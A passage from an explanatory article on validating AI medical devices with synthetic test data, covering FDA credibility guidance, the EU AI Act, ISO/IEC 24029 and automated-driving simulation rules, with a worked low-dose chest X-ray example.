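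| 5. Set the level of rigour | Measure three X-ray machines instead of one |
| 6. Argue that the plan would be sufficient | Explain why three machines represent those in use |
| 7. Generate the evidence | Carry out the checks and comparisons |
| 8. Judge whether the results are sufficient | Explain any goal that the simulation missed |
| 9. Write a credibility report | Include the limitations |

Model risk depends on how much the simulation influences the decision compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. In the example, a missed pneumonia could be serious, but real half-dose images also contribute to the decision. If the manufacturer had only simulated images, their influence would be high, and so would the risk. The FDA recommends choosing the level of rigour according to this risk. It also encourages manufacturers to ask for feedback after step 6, before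 they spend money on the tests.

Pathmanathan also distinguished verification from validation. Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly, which requires no real data. Validation uses real data to check whether the results agree with the real world. If the program is meant to double the variance of the noise but doubles its standard deviation instead, verification should find the error. If the program works as designed but its designers forgot that the detector adds its own noise, only a comparison with real measurements will reveal the problem.

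Validation doesn't always require matching each simulated patient to a real one. The guidance lists eight kinds of evidence that can support validation, including laboratory measurements, comparisons with animal or clinical data, and comparisons between a whole virtual population and data on a real one. Population comparisons suit simulated patients such as those in M-SYNTH, who have no individual real counterparts, but they are weaker than paired data for estimating a classifier's error.

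Pathmanathan stressed that the guidance is general and doesn't prescribe how much credibility a particular submission needs. Manufacturers also can't assume that existing simulators have been through such a process. The FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program*, which researches these methods, says the problems it is working on include scarce validation data and many models that haven't been rigorously evaluated.

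### The EU AI Act and technical standards

In the EU, the AI Act will add requirements to those of the device regulations. Under the Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, and the X-ray classifier would normally need that assessment. Article 10 covers data, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A combination of datasets can meet these requirements even if no single dataset does. This seems to allow synthetic cases to fill a gap in a real test set, provided the synthetic cases are representative.

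Article 10 neither approves nor forbids purely synthetic test data. Its 2024 wording mentions synthetic data only in a rule about sensitive personal information. Developers may use such information to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. This rule does not give general permission to replace real test cases.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and manufacturers must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the article also requires measures against attacks such as adversarial examples. It doesn't set a minimum score or prescribe a test. A manufacturer that tests only adversarial noise would cover part of the article but learn little about how the system performs on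 images from a new scanner, because robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amending law had postponed these requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the later date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. It separately proposed changing how the Act's requirements apply to medical devices, so manufacturers should check the consolidated law before planning around that date. The device regulations apply in the meantime.

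ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, is more specific about methods. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which developers use to try to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input within a defined region. For instance, they might prove that changing any pixels in a particular X-ray by up to 0.01 each cannot alter the classifier's answer.

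Such a proof covers infinitely many altered images without generating any of them, but it doesn't extend beyond the chosen region. If low-dose noise has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, about a third of the pixels will change by more than 0.01, so the proof won't apply. The developer could widen the region, but it would then also contain images that no scanner would produce, which may make a proof impossible.

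The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards to support the AI Act, including ones on data quality and on accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following ISO/IEC 24029 alone does not create this presumption. Until the European standards are in place, manufacturers have to justify their own choice of tests.

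### What automated driving already requires

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use virtual tests as part of their evidence if they show that the simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurate and correct they are, how competently people use them, and whether they suit their purpose.

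| Part of the assessment | What a vehicle manufacturer has to document | Use for synthetic X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Versions of the tools, the team's expertise, and the origin of inputs and outputs | Transfers directly |
| Description and analysis | Scope, assumptions, limitations, uncertainty and the consequences of errors | Transfers directly |
| Verification | Whether the code and calculations are correct, and which inputs affect the results most | Transfers to physical simulations, and partly to learned generators |
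| Validation | Agreement with physical tests, by suitable measures and against a set accuracy requirement | Transfers, but real comparison data are harder to obtain |

The management step addresses a weakness of synthetic testing. If a supplier updates its image generator, the earlier comparison of its images with real X-rays may no longer apply. A manufacturer that hasn't recorded which version made which images can't tell how many of its results are affected.

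Sensitivity analysis, which is part of verification, would also be useful for medical devices. A developer could separately vary the simulated detector noise and the simulated scatter by 10%. If the classifier's detection rate changes by 0.2 points with noise and 6 points with scatter, the developer knows to put more effort into measuring scatter on the real machine.

The two fields differ most in validation. A vehicle manufacturer can repeatedly recreate many scenarios on a test track, but a hospital can't X-ray a patient ten times at different doses to test software. It can use a phantom, an object that absorbs radiation roughly as a chest does, but a phantom doesn't reproduce the subtle, varied signs of pneumonia. Phantom measurements can therefore confirm the simulated noise and little else, and the classifier's manufacturer still needs X-rays of real patients to study its errors.

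Validation also has to cover each condition separately, since the simulated intersection in Eindhoven reproduced the effects of both darkness and rain inaccurately. Similarly, a simulator that accurately reproduces half-dose X-rays of standing patients may not accurately reproduce those from a bedside machine.

Some requirements for driving simulations don't apply to a classifier that reads finished X-rays. For example, a driving simulation has to reproduce how steering and braking change what the cameras record next, including delays between components.

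### Two claims about low-dose X-rays

Suppose hospitals want to halve the radiation dose, and the manufacturer wants to know whether its classifier will still find pneumonia. Half as many X-ray photons will reach the detector, which makes the image grainier. If a pixel receives 10,000 photons on average, the random variation has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, or 1% of the average. With 5,000 photons, it is about 71, or 1.4%.

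The manufacturer can imitate this change in a real full-dose image if it has the raw detector values. Halving a value of about 10,000 gives the right average, 5,000, but also halves the standard deviation from 100 to 50. The variance is then 50² = 2,500, whereas a real half-dose image would have a variance of 5,000. The manufacturer therefore adds random noise with a variance of 2,500. This calculation leaves out noise from the detector's electronics and any later image processing, so the manufacturer has to check the result against real half-dose measurements.

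The manufacturer then tests the classifier on 1,000 real pneumonia X-rays from three hospitals that played no part in development. The numbers in this example are invented. The classifier finds 880 pneumonias in the original images and 860 in the simulated half-dose versions. It misses 30 that it found in the originals and finds 10 that it missed there, so the detection rate falls by 2 percentage points, plus or minus about 1.2. The manufacturer also collects 400 real half-dose X-rays with confirmed pneumonia from other hospitals that already use the lower setting. The classifier finds 340 of them, or 85%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points.

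The documents would support this claim:

> In X-rays from three independent hospitals, simulated noise equivalent to half the dose lowered the detection rate from 88% to 86%. The rate on a separate set of real half-dose X-rays was 85%.

The claim describes the change, identifies which result is simulated and gives a real result beside it. The manufacturer would report the margins of error for both. The synthetic images supplement real evidence, which corresponds to level 1 or 2 in the British scheme, and the noise calculation could be assessed under the FDA's credibility procedure. The 400 real images come from different patients, so they don't prove that the 2-point fall is exactly right, but they make a much larger fall less likely unless those patients were easier to diagnose. The manufacturer should also report how many healthy patients the classifier wrongly flags, because extra grain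 could look like disease. After launch, the manufacturer could monitor both kinds of error at hospitals that adopt the lower dose.

A claim that the documents wouldn't support might read:

> The classifier finds 86% of pneumonias in intensive-care patients at half the usual dose, as shown by a test on 10,000 synthetic X-rays.

Suppose the manufacturer made these images with a generator trained on the classifier's own training data, which came from one hospital and included few intensive-care patients. Because there are so many images, the sampling error is only about 0.7 points, but that figure leaves out any error in the generator. The evidence is at level 4, the test data aren't independent of the training data, and nobody has shown that they represent the patients in the claim. Under the FDA draft, the manufacturer would struggle to explain why the images are fit for this purpose, and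 the IMDRF group doubts that synthetic data can replace human data in validation.

To support this claim, the manufacturer would need real half-dose X-rays from intensive care, with diagnoses that don't depend on the classifier. Describing the generator in more detail would not be enough. If the manufacturer had enough real X-rays, each matched to a synthetic counterpart, it could statistically correct the result from the synthetic images and report a proper margin of error. Otherwise, it could still use the 10,000 images to look for weaknesses, or exclude these X-rays from the intended use.
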